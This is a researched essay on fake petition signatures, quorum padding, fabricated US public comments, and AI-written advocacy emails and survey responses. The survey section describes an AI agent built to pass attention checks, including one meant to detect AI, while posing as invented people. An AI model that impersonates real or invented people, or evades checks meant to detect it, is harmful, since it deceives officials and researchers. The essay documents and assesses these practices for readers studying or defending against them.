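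Switzerland has not removed collectors' financial motive to pad petitions. In September 2026 the upper house of parliament voted against a ban on paid signature collection, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate rejects ban on commercial signature collection for referendums* (2026). A ban would have had drawbacks, because groups with few volunteers may have no other way to collect 100,000 signatures.

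### Checking signatures after the count

The European Union has its member states verify signatures. A European Citizens' Initiative, which asks the European Commission to propose a law, needs a million valid signatures. People can sign online, but they must give personal details that their own government can compare with its records. The running total on the website has no legal force until the governments have finished checking. The organisers of "Stop Destroying Videogames", an initiative against publishers who make games unplayable after selling them, kept collecting after passing a million because they expected officials to reject some signatures. Enough were valid for the initiative to go to the Commission.

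This arrangement combines the ease of an online petition with something like an electoral roll. But newspapers report the unverified total during the campaign, so false signatures can make the petition seem to be gaining support before officials remove them. The British website has the same problem, and it has no later check against government records.

Officials can detect invented people in a petition by checking a random sample of signatures. Suppose organisers submit 1.2 million signatures and a tenth are false. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about 200 false ones, and officials could use it to estimate the false share of the whole petition to within about 1.3 percentage points. They could then be confident that more than a million signatures were valid.

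Sampling is much worse at finding people who signed twice. Suppose all the names on the same petition are real, but 60,000 people signed twice. Officials will notice a repeat only if both of a person's signatures land in the sample, and the chance of that is about 1 in 360,000 for each person. They would most likely find no repeats, even though 60,000 signatures should not count. To catch repeats, officials have to compare every entry with every other. A computer can do this quickly with typed entries, but clerks working from rolls of paper, as in 1848, had no practical way to do it.

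### Two ways to attack a quorum

A quorum invites padding in both directions, because a fake member can help a meeting by attending or obstruct it by staying away. Let an organisation have N members, and let its rules require a share q of them to be present. Suppose that a honest members attend and that a padder enrols k fake members, who attend too. The fakes raise the attendance to a + k, but they also raise the membership to N + k. The meeting is valid if

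a + k ≥ q(N + k),

which rearranges to

k ≥ (qN − a)/(1 − q).

If a group has 1,000 members and a quorum of one half, a meeting with 300 people present is 200 short. Someone padding the meeting with fake members would need 400 of them, because each one adds one person to the attendance but also adds half a person to the quorum. With 400 fakes, 700 of 1,400 members are present, which is exactly half.

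A padder who can answer for existing members needs to impersonate only 200, because the membership stays at 1,000. That is half as many as the padder would need when enrolling new members, and it would be a third as many if the quorum were two thirds. However, an impersonated member may later read the minutes and object.

Anyone who pads a poorly attended meeting up to its quorum may also gain control of the vote. In the example, the 400 fakes outnumber the 300 honest members and can pass whatever they like. With newly enrolled fakes, this happens whenever honest attendance is below

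qN/(2 − q),

or about 333 people in an organisation of 1,000 with a quorum of one half. The quorum exists to stop a small group from deciding for everybody, and here it forces the padder to bring enough voices to do exactly that.

To block a decision, the fakes join and stay at home. Honest attendance remains at a, while the requirement rises to q(N + k), so the meeting fails when

k > a/q − N.

If a quorum is half the members and 600 of 1,000 attend, someone can block it by adding 201 fake members to the roll, because 600 is just under half of 1,201. The fake members never attend, so nobody has to impersonate them and nobody at the meeting has reason to question them.

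If real opponents walk out, the attack can need far fewer fake members. If 100 of the 600 leave, the remaining 500 are exactly enough, and a single fake absentee makes the meeting invalid. Each real member who leaves has the same effect as two fake absentees, because a departure lowers attendance by one, while a fake absentee raises the requirement by only a half. A neglected membership list can also invalidate a meeting without any plot, because members who have died or lost interest still count towards the requirement.

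An organisation can stop absent fake members from blocking its meetings by setting the quorum at a fixed number, such as 500 people. But this makes it easier to use fakes to reach a quorum, because new members no longer raise the number required. A padder with 300 honest people in the room then needs only 200 new members instead of 400. Closing the membership list before announcing the meeting works against both attacks, unless the padder has already enrolled the fakes. An annual fee makes it more expensive to enrol them in advance. At £20 each, 400 fake members cost £8,000 a year to keep, even if the padder never uses them.

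Online meetings weaken the oldest safeguard, the chair's ability to see who is in the room. If the software counts every logged-in account, one person at a single desk can be counted as 400 members. A roll call helps only if members must do something a program cannot, and AI agents can now answer questions in text or in a synthetic voice. The chair therefore has to compare the people on screen with a list of members whose identities somebody has already checked.

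## What happened when millions of public comments were fake?

Anyone may reply when a US government agency asks the public about a draft rule, so the agency can't check replies against a membership list the way a meeting can check attendance. This procedure is called notice and comment, and a federal law, the Administrative Procedure Act, governs it. The agency publishes its proposal and accepts written comments, usually for some weeks. It then issues a final rule with an explanation that answers the substantive points. Opponents can ask a court to strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious", and arguing that the agency failed to answer such points helps their case.

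An agency must reply to a good argument even if only one person submits it. Cultural Heritage Partners (2026), a law firm that advises people on writing comments, explains that agencies need to answer only distinct arguments, however many copies they receive, and need not give an argument more weight because many people made it. Form letters sent in bulk generally have no bearing on later lawsuits.

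Commenters don't have to identify themselves, and agencies don't have to check the names they give, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Fake names can therefore inflate the total number of comments, which journalists, politicians and lobbyists pay attention to.

### Eighteen million false comments

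In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, adopted net neutrality rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging for faster delivery. When the FCC proposed to repeal the rules in 2017, it received a record of more than 22 million comments. In May 2021 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced that her investigation had found nearly 18 million of them were fake. Tali Arbel's Associated Press story *New York Attorney General* (2021) gave the breakdown, and Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments* covered the invented identities.

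| Who sent them | Fake comments | Position | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign funded by the broadband industry | 8.5 million | For repeal | Real people who had not agreed |
| A 19-year-old college student in California | 7.7 million | Against repeal | Invented |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against repeal | Invented, many with addresses outside the US |

Fake comments outnumbered the rest by about four to one. The two sides' fakes nearly cancelled out by accident, with 9.3 million against repeal and 8.5 million from the industry for it. Removing only some of the fakes can make a count more misleading. Someone who removed only the industry's would have been left with about 13.5 million comments, most of them fakes from the other side.

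The student could send so many comments because the FCC had few, if any, defences against software that submitted them automatically. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021) also reports that when the comment site went offline earlier, after a television comedian discussed net neutrality, the FCC's chief information officer blamed a deliberate attack. The FCC's inspector general later concluded that the system had probably just failed to cope with the number of real people trying to comment.

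By December 2017 the false names were public knowledge. The day before the FCC was due to vote, Josh Shapiro, then Pennsylvania's Attorney General, and 17 other attorneys general asked it to wait until investigators had finished (the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *18 Attorneys General Cite Huge Amount of Fake Comments*). The FCC voted on schedule and repealed the rules, more than three years before the New York investigation ended.

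### How contractors faked consent

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members included AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign. Its lobbying firm hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. They were supposed to use gift cards and prize draws to attract visitors to websites, then ask them to add their names to a comment. With the visitors' consent, this would have been an ordinary, legitimate mass comment campaign, which is an organised effort to send an agency many similar comments.

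Nearly every lead generator took names and addresses it already held and, without asking the people they belonged to, reported that they had agreed. One, LCX, had promised to recruit people through online advertisements. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, investigators found that it had copied about 1.4 million people's details from records stolen in a data breach and dumped online in 2016. For most of its other comments, about 100,000, it reused details it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier.

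The contractors also faked the evidence of consent. When people complained that they had never commented, a lead generator called Fluent allegedly lied to the industry group and made up the web pages where it had supposedly asked for their consent, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. Others passed the work to subcontractors, one of which didn't run the right kind of website. One company used a text-generation program to produce more than a million comments, years before the first popular chatbots.

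An official who compared the comments with an electoral roll would have found many of the real names there, but few of the names the student invented. However, real people could discover that somebody had used their names and complain, a risk the padders avoided by inventing names.

Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and so did not find that they had broken New York law. But they did find that the organisers had ignored red flags, which according to MediaPost included complaints from people whose identities the contractors had used. The New Statesman (2021) quotes the investigators as criticising the campaign for "paying dubious vendors for volume rather than quality". A contractor paid by volume has the same incentive as a Swiss signature collector paid per name, and nobody checked the names on these comments afterwards.

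The Attorney General's office reached settlements with six companies. In 2021, Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, React2Media $550,000 and Opt-Intelligence $150,000. Three more companies settled in 2023 for a total of $615,000, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. LCX and its principals paid $500,000 of that total. Lead ID, which had fabricated responses for 1.5 million people, paid $30,000, or two cents per person.

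The industry paid roughly 49 cents for each of its 8.5 million fake comments, or slightly less if the budget also covered the half million fake letters that the campaign sent to Congress. The settlements came to about $5 million, more than the campaign cost, but they also covered other work by the campaign's lead generators. Investigators linked these companies to over a million fake comments in other rulemakings and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions. Spread over all these fakes, the penalties average about 37 cents each. The contractors paid them four to six years later, and the organisation that bought the comments was not fined.

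The Attorney General's office recommended that agencies at least add CAPTCHAs and require intermediaries to disclose their role in submitting comments. A CAPTCHA might have stopped the student's software, but a campaign with $4.2 million could have hired people to solve the puzzles. Disclosure would have given officials someone to ask for proof of consent, but a contractor willing to fabricate a web page could also have fabricated the proof.

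### Comments from the dead

In March 2026 the US Department of Labor proposed a rule to make it easier for 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer, to invest in assets such as private equity and cryptocurrency. The Trump administration considered the rule a priority. Nearly 40,000 comments arrived before the 1 June deadline, and in August Bloomberg reported that close to 12,000 comments supporting the rule showed signs of fabrication.

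*Top Trump Priority Sees Wave of Support. There's Just One Catch* (Rashid, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's finding that the suspect comments all followed one of five templates, with identical punctuation and line breaks, and arrived between 29 April and 5 May. None included an e-mail address, a city or a signature. One carried the name of a woman who had died the previous December, and another the name of a former diplomat who had died in 2024. A retired professor said that the comment in his name did not reflect his views at all.

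Identical wording alone proves little, because honest campaigns also give their supporters a text to send. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) reports that Bloomberg tried to contact dozens of the people named and found five cases in which they or their relatives denied sending the comment. Reporters looked for people with unusual names, whom they could trace, so the five cases cannot be used to estimate how many of the 12,000 comments were fake. The case for wider fabrication depends on what the comments have in common. If one sender supplied the whole batch within a week, and included dead people, there is little reason to trust the other names. More than two dozen investment firms, trade groups and advocacy organisations that supported the rule told Bloomberg they did not know who was responsible.

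The Department of Labor had received warnings about this kind of fraud before. ThinkAdvisor's *Sens. Warren, Murray Probe DOL on Fake Fiduciary Rule Comments* (2020) describes a letter from three senators that cited a Wall Street Journal analysis of comments on an earlier rule, about financial advisers. In that analysis, 40 percent of the people who responded said they had not written the comments published under their names.

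The law firm Gibson Dunn sorted the comments on the 401(k) rule before the scandal. Its *DOL 401k Rule Comment Analysis* (2026) counted about 12,000 form letters in favour and 31,000 against, so 28 percent supported the rule. Among comments of 500 words or more, 121 were in favour and 101 against, or 55 percent in support. Neither figure measures public opinion. Few members of the public write 500 words about pension regulation, and many of those who do are probably paid to.

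The two analyses also disagree about the 31,000 opposing comments. Gibson Dunn treated them as form letters, while Rashid reports that they varied in wording and arrived throughout the comment period. Both could be partly right, because some advocacy websites let supporters edit a suggested text before sending it. But varied wording is weak evidence that comments are genuine if software can generate the variations.

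### A counter that anyone could change

The fake comments described so far carried names. In July 2026, Haddad and Marcum found that people could raise the official comment count on regulations.gov, the website more than 200 federal agencies use to collect comments, without even a name. They described the flaw in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026).

Commenters who attached a file could tick "yes" to indicate that it contained comments from more than one person or organisation. They could then enter any number from 1 to 999,999, and the website added that number to the total. This made sense because a charity might upload a single file with comments from thousands of supporters, but nothing checked the number against the file.

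On 16 July Haddad and Marcum tested this on a wilderness notice from the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land. The notice had 310 comments that morning. They submitted one comment, entered 999,999, and by the next day the total had passed a million. Readers had to click through to a page of frequently asked questions to learn how the counter worked.

The flaw probably distorted coverage of a much bigger dispute. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, had proposed letting political appointees decide which research receives federal grants. On 9 July, Eos, a science magazine, reported more than 98,900 comments. The comment period closed four days later, and McKenzie (2026), a science policy reporter, gave the final total as 496,769. Campaigns often peak just before a deadline, which could explain the increase, but OMB later published only 164,654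 comments.

Haddad and Marcum had argued in July that the true number was probably close to the 50,000 or so then published. They rightly doubted the headline figure, but their estimate was too low by a factor of three. Even 164,654 may understate how many people took part, because a file with 10,000 genuine signatures appears as one published comment. One reader replied to their article with a link to political scientist Devin Judge-Lord's research site. The reader reported auditing every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and finding that no established organisation had inflated its number. The reader suggested letting only registered organisations upload comments in bulk, since they have reputations to lose.

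The opposition to OMB's proposal was real, even though the comment total was false. Tech Policy Press analysed about 51,000 of the published comments and found that 94 percent opposed the proposal. Only about one in eight of the opposing comments came from a form-letter campaign, while most of the supporting comments came from a single form letter. The counter did not record whether comments were for or against, but readers who knew that nearly all commenters were opposed would naturally take a larger total to mean more opposition.

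In October, Marcum and Haddad (2026) published a wider check, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, which compared the number of comments received with the number published for a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. The two numbers were close for most rules. But an order about the maintenance of a single aircraft model showed 656,575 comments received and four published, and a Copyright Office rule about royalty payments showed 91,510 received and none published. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that somebody had inflated these totals, but could think of no other cause. A typing mistake seems at least as likely as deliberate inflation, because few people have any reason to inflate the comment count for an order about aircraft maintenance.

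A large gap between the number of comments received and the number published can also have an innocent explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency often publishes one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones. It received 121,798 comments on its rule about which waters federal law protects and published 2,095, including 47 that each represented a mass campaign.

The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026 and rewrote the description of the count six days later. Marcum and Haddad dated the change from archived copies of the site's code. The old totals remain uncorrected, so the wilderness notice still shows 1,037,743 comments received, nearly all of them from the researchers' test.

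### Growth in a few large disputes

These problems matter more as the number of comments grows. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) used data on 62,432 rulemakings to measure how many comments agencies published on regulations.gov.

| Period | Average published per year |
|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 46,000 |
| 2008–2015 | 279,000 |
| 2016–2025 | 1,520,000 |

The average number of comments per year rose about 33-fold from the first period to the last. The increase came from a small number of disputes that attracted huge responses, which happened more often over time. Agencies did not open correspondingly more rulemakings. Few rules draw 100,000 comments, so the average of roughly 300 per rulemaking is of little use to an official trying to predict how many a rule will draw.

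The early figures are less reliable because agencies moved to the website gradually and sometimes gave old documents the wrong dates. The data also omit agencies with their own systems, including the FCC, whose net neutrality proceeding alone drew more comments than the 19.8 million in the whole data set.

Advocacy groups have made it much easier for real supporters to comment, often with a prepared text and a button, so this growth is not in itself evidence of fraud. Most of the increase also came before AI could write a convincing letter. But officials increasingly receive too many comments for anyone to read closely, which makes a false batch easier to hide. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, asked the public for information on how agencies process comments.

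### Does the number change the rule?

When Bloomberg asked about the suspect 401(k) comments, a Department of Labor spokesperson said that reviewers consider the substance of a comment, not who sent it or how many others made the same point. That accurately describes the law, but in practice officials might be swayed by the number of comments.

Agencies do change rules in response to comments. *When Will They Listen?*, a study from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, and significantly less often when it asked for a change of substance. Mass campaigns usually want a rule adopted or dropped, so they tend to make the kind of request that agencies grant less often.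 Because the study measured changes by issue, it doesn't show whether the thousandth letter about an issue makes any difference.

Professional lobbyists seem to rely on information. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* classifies comments that firms and interest groups sent on important financial rules, looking for two tactics: describing what a policy would do, and threatening the regulator with trouble from the courts or Congress. The vast majority of comments were purely informational. This is indirect evidence that arguments work better than pressure, since these groups have money at stake and experience of what regulators respond to. But they may apply pressure elsewhere, such as in private meetings with members of Congress.

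Judge-Lord's *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, from a longer study of pressure campaigns, gives more reason to think that the number of commenters matters. Agencies were much more likely to discuss distributive justice (who gains and who loses from a policy) when commenters raised it, and the likelihood rose as more people did so. General attention to a rule could have a similar effect, even when commenters did not mention justice.

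This result concerns what agencies discuss when they justify a rule, which can change without the rule changing. It is also hard to tell whether the number of complaints caused the discussion. A rule that would plainly harm a poor neighbourhood tends to attract many complaints, and officials might have discussed the harm if only one person had complained. The finding is still some evidence against the claim that agencies consider only the substance of comments, because repeating a comment adds no substance.

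Judge-Lord is more confident that campaigns influence members of Congress, at least if the number of comments reflects how hard a coalition is lobbying in other ways. Members of Congress have to win elections, so they have a reason to care how many people object to a rule, and they can press the agency themselves. A large total could therefore affect a rule even if the agency gave it no weight. The broadband campaign sent fake letters to Congress as well as fake comments to the FCC, which would make sense if its organisers expected Congress to put pressure on the FCC.

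An essay republished by the Center for Progressive Reform, a US think tank, argues that agencies should take mass comments more seriously as expressions of what people value. Many regulatory decisions do involve values as well as technical facts, and it seems odd to invite the public to comment and then ignore what most people say. But the proposal would also give people more reason to submit fake comments. At present, an agency that ignores repetition loses little when the repeated comments are fake. If it began to give weight to the number of comments, a fake comment costing 49 cents could buy some influence over the rule.

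Advocates and the press already use comment totals as evidence. The Environmental Protection Network's *Nearly 500,000 Comments Submitted in Response to Trump Administration's Proposal* (2026) cited the inflated figure as a sign of public concern the day after comments closed. Axios' *Trump rule for private equity in 401(k)s gets 40k comments* (2026) reported that thousands of supportive comments mentioned the "democratization" of investment. Ten weeks later, Bloomberg cast doubt on most of the supportive comments. Fake comments can therefore influence a debate as it happens, and corrections may come after most readers have lost interest.

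An agency can also want the numbers for its own purposes. According to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*, the broadband campaign wrote in an internal planning document that apparent public support would give the FCC "cover" for its proposed repeal. On that plan, the comments only had to make a decision that the FCC already favoured easier to defend. Studies that look for changes between the draft and the final rule would miss this effect, because the rule would be the same with or without the fake comments.

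## What do AI systems add to mass comments, letters and surveys?

Officials have long detected padding by looking for repeated wording or by writing back to the supposed senders, and AI weakens both methods. Reporters could spot the suspect 401(k) comments because they all followed one of five templates. The sender could have avoided this repetition by asking a language model to word each comment differently. An AI agent can also read an official's reply and answer it as the supposed sender, which a form-filling script cannot do.

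### Letters that never repeat

In the net neutrality dispute, only 6 percent of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total. Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner give these figures in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* and conclude that the manipulation was easy to detect. One campaign tried to vary its text by swapping synonyms. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss analyzes one of its sentences, which had eight segments with three options for each. That allows 3⁸, or 6,561, versions, but anyone who compares a few hundred of them can reconstruct the template. A language model can write without a template and give each letter its own structure, argument and personal story.

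Repetition also saves officials a great deal of reading. *AI for Processing Public Comments* (2026), by the consultancy Cadmus, describes a 2023 Environmental Protection Agency proposal to limit certain long-lasting chemicals in drinking water. The proposal drew about 122,200 comments, some 120,500 of them from mass mailings. If officials read one copy of each mailing and spent two minutes on each of the other 1,700 comments, they would need about 57 hours. If every letter had been worded differently, they would have had to read them all, because any one might contain a new argument that the agency had to answer. That would have taken more than 4,000 hours, or two years of work for one person.

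Some agencies now use software to sort comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. Sorting comments this way makes it easy to tally opinion, and padding distorts that tally.

Advocacy companies advertise varied wording. Legisletter, which sells personalised letters, warns customers that agencies count 500 identical comments as one. CiviClick, a Washington company, explains in *An AI-Powered Content Boom Is Coming to Advocacy* that a client supplies a default message, which the software can make more conservative, more progressive or angrier, or rewrite in the dialect of South Boston. Anderson writes in *How to Avoid Your Advocacy Emails from Getting Caught in Spam Filters* that New/Mode,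 a competitor, offers to rotate messages so that a campaign will "appear organic", and that supporters always review and edit the message before sending it. If they do, the campaign is legitimate, but officials can no longer see that one organisation drafted all the letters.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The best-known case is in southern California, where the South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people. The district spent nearly two years drafting two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have imposed fees on gas appliances and set targets for electric heat pumps' share of heater sales, rising from 30 percent in 2027 to 90 percent in 2036. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

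Before its vote in June 2025, the board received more than 20,000 emails against the rules. An agenda item usually gets fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. The Los Angeles Times later used public records to trace the emails to the company CiviClick, in a story that GovTech reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

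District staff had doubts about the emails. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the officer's own agency had written. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that several others came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. Staff wrote to 172 of the named senders to ask whether they knew about the messages. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent theirs and three said they knew nothing about the messages.

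We can learn very little about 20,000 emails from five replies. The false share of the 172 emails could be anywhere from under 2 percent, if everyone who stayed silent had agreed to the message, to nearly 99 percent, if none of them had. Even if the five were a random sample of all senders, the 95 percent confidence interval for the false share would run from about 15 to 95 percent. They probably were not random, since someone who discovers that a stranger has used their name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers clicking a button. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

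It is also unclear what AI contributed. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told both the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that the company offers AI tools to clients but did not use them in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts this. Clevinger says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. That is about one email for every 25 people contacted, a plausible rate for people who had taken part in similar campaigns before. Later accounts are often more confident than the evidence allows. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, for example, blames "AI agents" in its subtitle, although nobody has shown that an agent wrote or sent any of the emails.

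Did the emails change the result? People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that they almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink boasted in a sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference". Klink and Clevinger both sell campaigns, however, so they have a reason to exaggerate. The board was under pressure from several other directions:

- Almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by Klink's count.
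- The gas company had objected formally in SoCalGas' *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024), arguing that the rules would burden consumers.
- A federal prosecutor had warned the board to expect a legal challenge if it penalised gas appliances.
- About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents among them were worried about the cost.

Two of the seven opponents would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass. With a margin that small, the emails may have been decisive, but so may any of the other pressures.

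In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's Attorney General and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The district is considering a system that would require human verification for every comment. Like a CAPTCHA, it would not stop an employee from submitting comments in other people's names.

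### Letters their senders had never seen

A similar but smaller campaign targeted air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area. An industry association called the Common Sense Coalition used Speak4, a platform that also advertises its AI, to send emails asking for more economic studies of clean air rules. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a public records request, and the San Francisco Chronicle found that the named senders of at least ten had not agreed to them, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026). That is at least about 12 percent of the 85, which is stronger evidence than the five replies in southern California. The emails went privately to board members, so supporters of the rules could not see them or respond at the time. The board still moved forward with its water heater rules in May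 2026, according to Evergreen Action's *Bay Area Air District Stands Firm Against Fossil Fuel Industry Lies* (2026).

Mass emails in North Carolina seem to have hurt the pipeline company they were meant to help. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) describes how the company, Williams, sought local support for 24 miles of new gas pipe. Dan Besse, one of Forsyth County's seven commissioners, estimated that they received between 1,000 and 1,500 nearly identical emails in favour, starting in July 2025. Some arrived at three in the morning, and one came from an address that began with "sexdemon". When commissioners wrote back, some of the supposed senders said they had never heard of the project.

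Williams said that residents had sent the emails themselves from a web page, where they could check the draft. But one of its employees told the commissioners that people had opted in "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure", and would not confirm that each had agreed to the specific message. If the campaign worked that way, it falls somewhere between a legitimate mass mailing and outright forgery, because the senders had agreed to support reliable energy in general but not a particular pipeline. CiviClick, which delivered the emails, said it was only a conduit for a campaign run by a third party.

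In August all seven commissioners voted for a resolution asking federal regulators to refuse the pipeline a permit unless Williams resolved the board's concerns. Besse had not expected even four votes against the pipeline. The commissioners had reasons besides the emails, including safety and electricity prices, but the board's Republican chairman said the emails made people wonder what else the company was being untruthful about, according to Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025).

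According to the same article, CiviClick claims that legislative staff are 86 percent less likely to flag its AI-written messages as form letters. The Forsyth emails were similar enough that the commissioners recognised them at once, so whoever ran the campaign either did not use the AI-writing feature or used it badly. In all three places, the false messages were discovered because real people denied sending them.

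Someone padding a campaign more carefully could invent people, as the student did in the net neutrality dispute, and have an AI agent manage their inboxes. Besse became suspicious partly because nobody ever wrote back to thank him for his response, but an agent could have sent a thousand different thank-you notes. Invented residents would still be missing from the electoral roll, and officials could not meet them in person. Officials therefore need to check that a name belongs to a real resident, then contact that resident through an address or telephone number that did not come from the email.

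According to Planning Magazine, a British service lets a citizen register an objection to housing projects and uses AI to send it automatically to every project under review. Each objection comes from a real person who presumably holds that opinion, so the service does not inflate the count for any one project. But if 500 people use it against 40 projects, planners receive 20,000 objections, many from people who have never looked at the plans. Because each objection no longer takes separate effort, the number of objections no longer shows which projects people mind most. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator who introduced a 2026 bill on AI comments, similarly says that government has relied on "some friction, some effort" in letter-writing to learn what matters to people.

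### Two experiments with older models

Long before these cases, researchers had tested whether machine-written letters could pass as human. In October 2019, Weiss further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on past public comments. A program then used the model to write and submit comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In four days it submitted 1,001 of the 1,810 comments the website received, or 55.3 percent. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew the machine-written comments.

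Weiss also asked 108 people to sort some comments into human-written and machine-written. They had practised on easier examples, but were right only 49.63 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They were paid online workers, and officials who read Medicaid comments every day might have done better. On the other hand, they failed to recognise the output of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards.

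In 2020, Kreps and Kriner compared how often state legislators replied to emails written by students and by GPT-3. The students wrote letters that took a left-wing or right-wing position on six issues, and the researchers gave these to GPT-3 as examples. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators. They reasoned that a busy office would not answer a letter that was obviously automated.

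Legislators replied to the machine-written letters only about two percentage points less often than to the human-written ones. The gap was almost zero on gun control and health, and about four points on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. Some of the machine-written letters contained mistakes, such as one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father, and at least one legislator noticed. Current models rarely make such errors, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

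A reply does not show that a letter changed anyone's mind. Each legislator also received only four or five emails, so the experiment shows that a single machine-written letter is believable, but not that 20,000 would go unnoticed. When so many letters suddenly arrive on an obscure subject, they look suspicious however well they are written, as the South Coast staff found.

### AI agents that answer surveys

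AI systems could also pad surveys, though this seems harder than padding a comment period because a respondent has to answer dozens of questions consistently. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent to test this. The agent received an invented age, income, education and home state, and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of attention checks, the questions researchers include to catch careless people and simple bots. When one question asked humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

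The agent also kept each character's answers consistent. Older characters had more children but spent no time at children's sports matches, since theirs had grown up. Characters with higher incomes paid more rent. When asked for the capitals of the US states, characters with postgraduate degrees got 95.5 percent right, and those who had not finished high school got 30 percent. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* points out that the overall score of about 75 percent was still far too high for ordinary people. A researcher who included enough obscure questions might therefore have noticed something odd.

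Many online surveys pay people to take part, so padding them with AI responses can be profitable. An AI response costs about five cents, while a human respondent earns about $1.50, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Someone who collects that payment for an AI response therefore makes about $1.45. In a poll of 1,500 honest respondents with 49 percent in favour of a policy, 31 false responses would create a majority in favour. They would cost about $1.55 and bring in about $46.50. This assumes that the pollster accepts anyone who signs up and does not adjust the results by age, region or party. Pollsters who choose people at random from a list of addresses are much less vulnerable.

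In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing a survey's questions is only part of the task. Westwood's agent started with a link to the survey. In practice, an agent would first have to join a company's panel of respondents, build up a believable history there and avoid looking like the padder's other agents, while the company monitored devices and behaviour. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so others cannot test the agent. One author works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey respondents, and another used to advise it, so both have an interest in the outcome. The objection is still sound, because Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not show how many agents are doing it.

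For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, researchers at Prolific recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and looked for signs that an AI agent was completing the survey. Fewer than 1 percent of the responses were likely to have come from AI, according to a summary in the newsletter *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026). The exception was Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where the figure was about 16 percent.

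The reliability of these figures depends on the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that, in a trial, Prolific's checker caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. The trial was small, so a checker that wrongly flags 1 percent of humans would still have had a 29 percent chance of flagging none of them. False alarms at that rate could account for all the suspected agents on most platforms, though not for the 16 percent on Mechanical Turk. The checker could also miss some agents, because the trial used only five AI systems and someone who studied the checker might build an agent that evades it.

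### Detecting AI text finds the wrong people

Prolific's checker looks for an AI agent taking the survey, but an agency that receives a letter has only the text and some technical details about how it arrived. Even so, Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some US agencies are considering systems to screen out comments AI may have written.

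In 2023, Kreps and Kriner put the accuracy of AI-text detectors at close to 90 percent. Both the detectors and the models have changed since then, so that figure is a poor guide to current performance, but it illustrates how errors add up. Suppose that AI wrote 2,000 of 20,000 comments, people wrote the rest, and a detector classifies 90 percent of each group correctly. It would flag 1,800 of the AI-written comments and 1,800 of the 18,000 human-written ones. If an agency threw out every flagged comment, half of the discarded comments would have been written by people.

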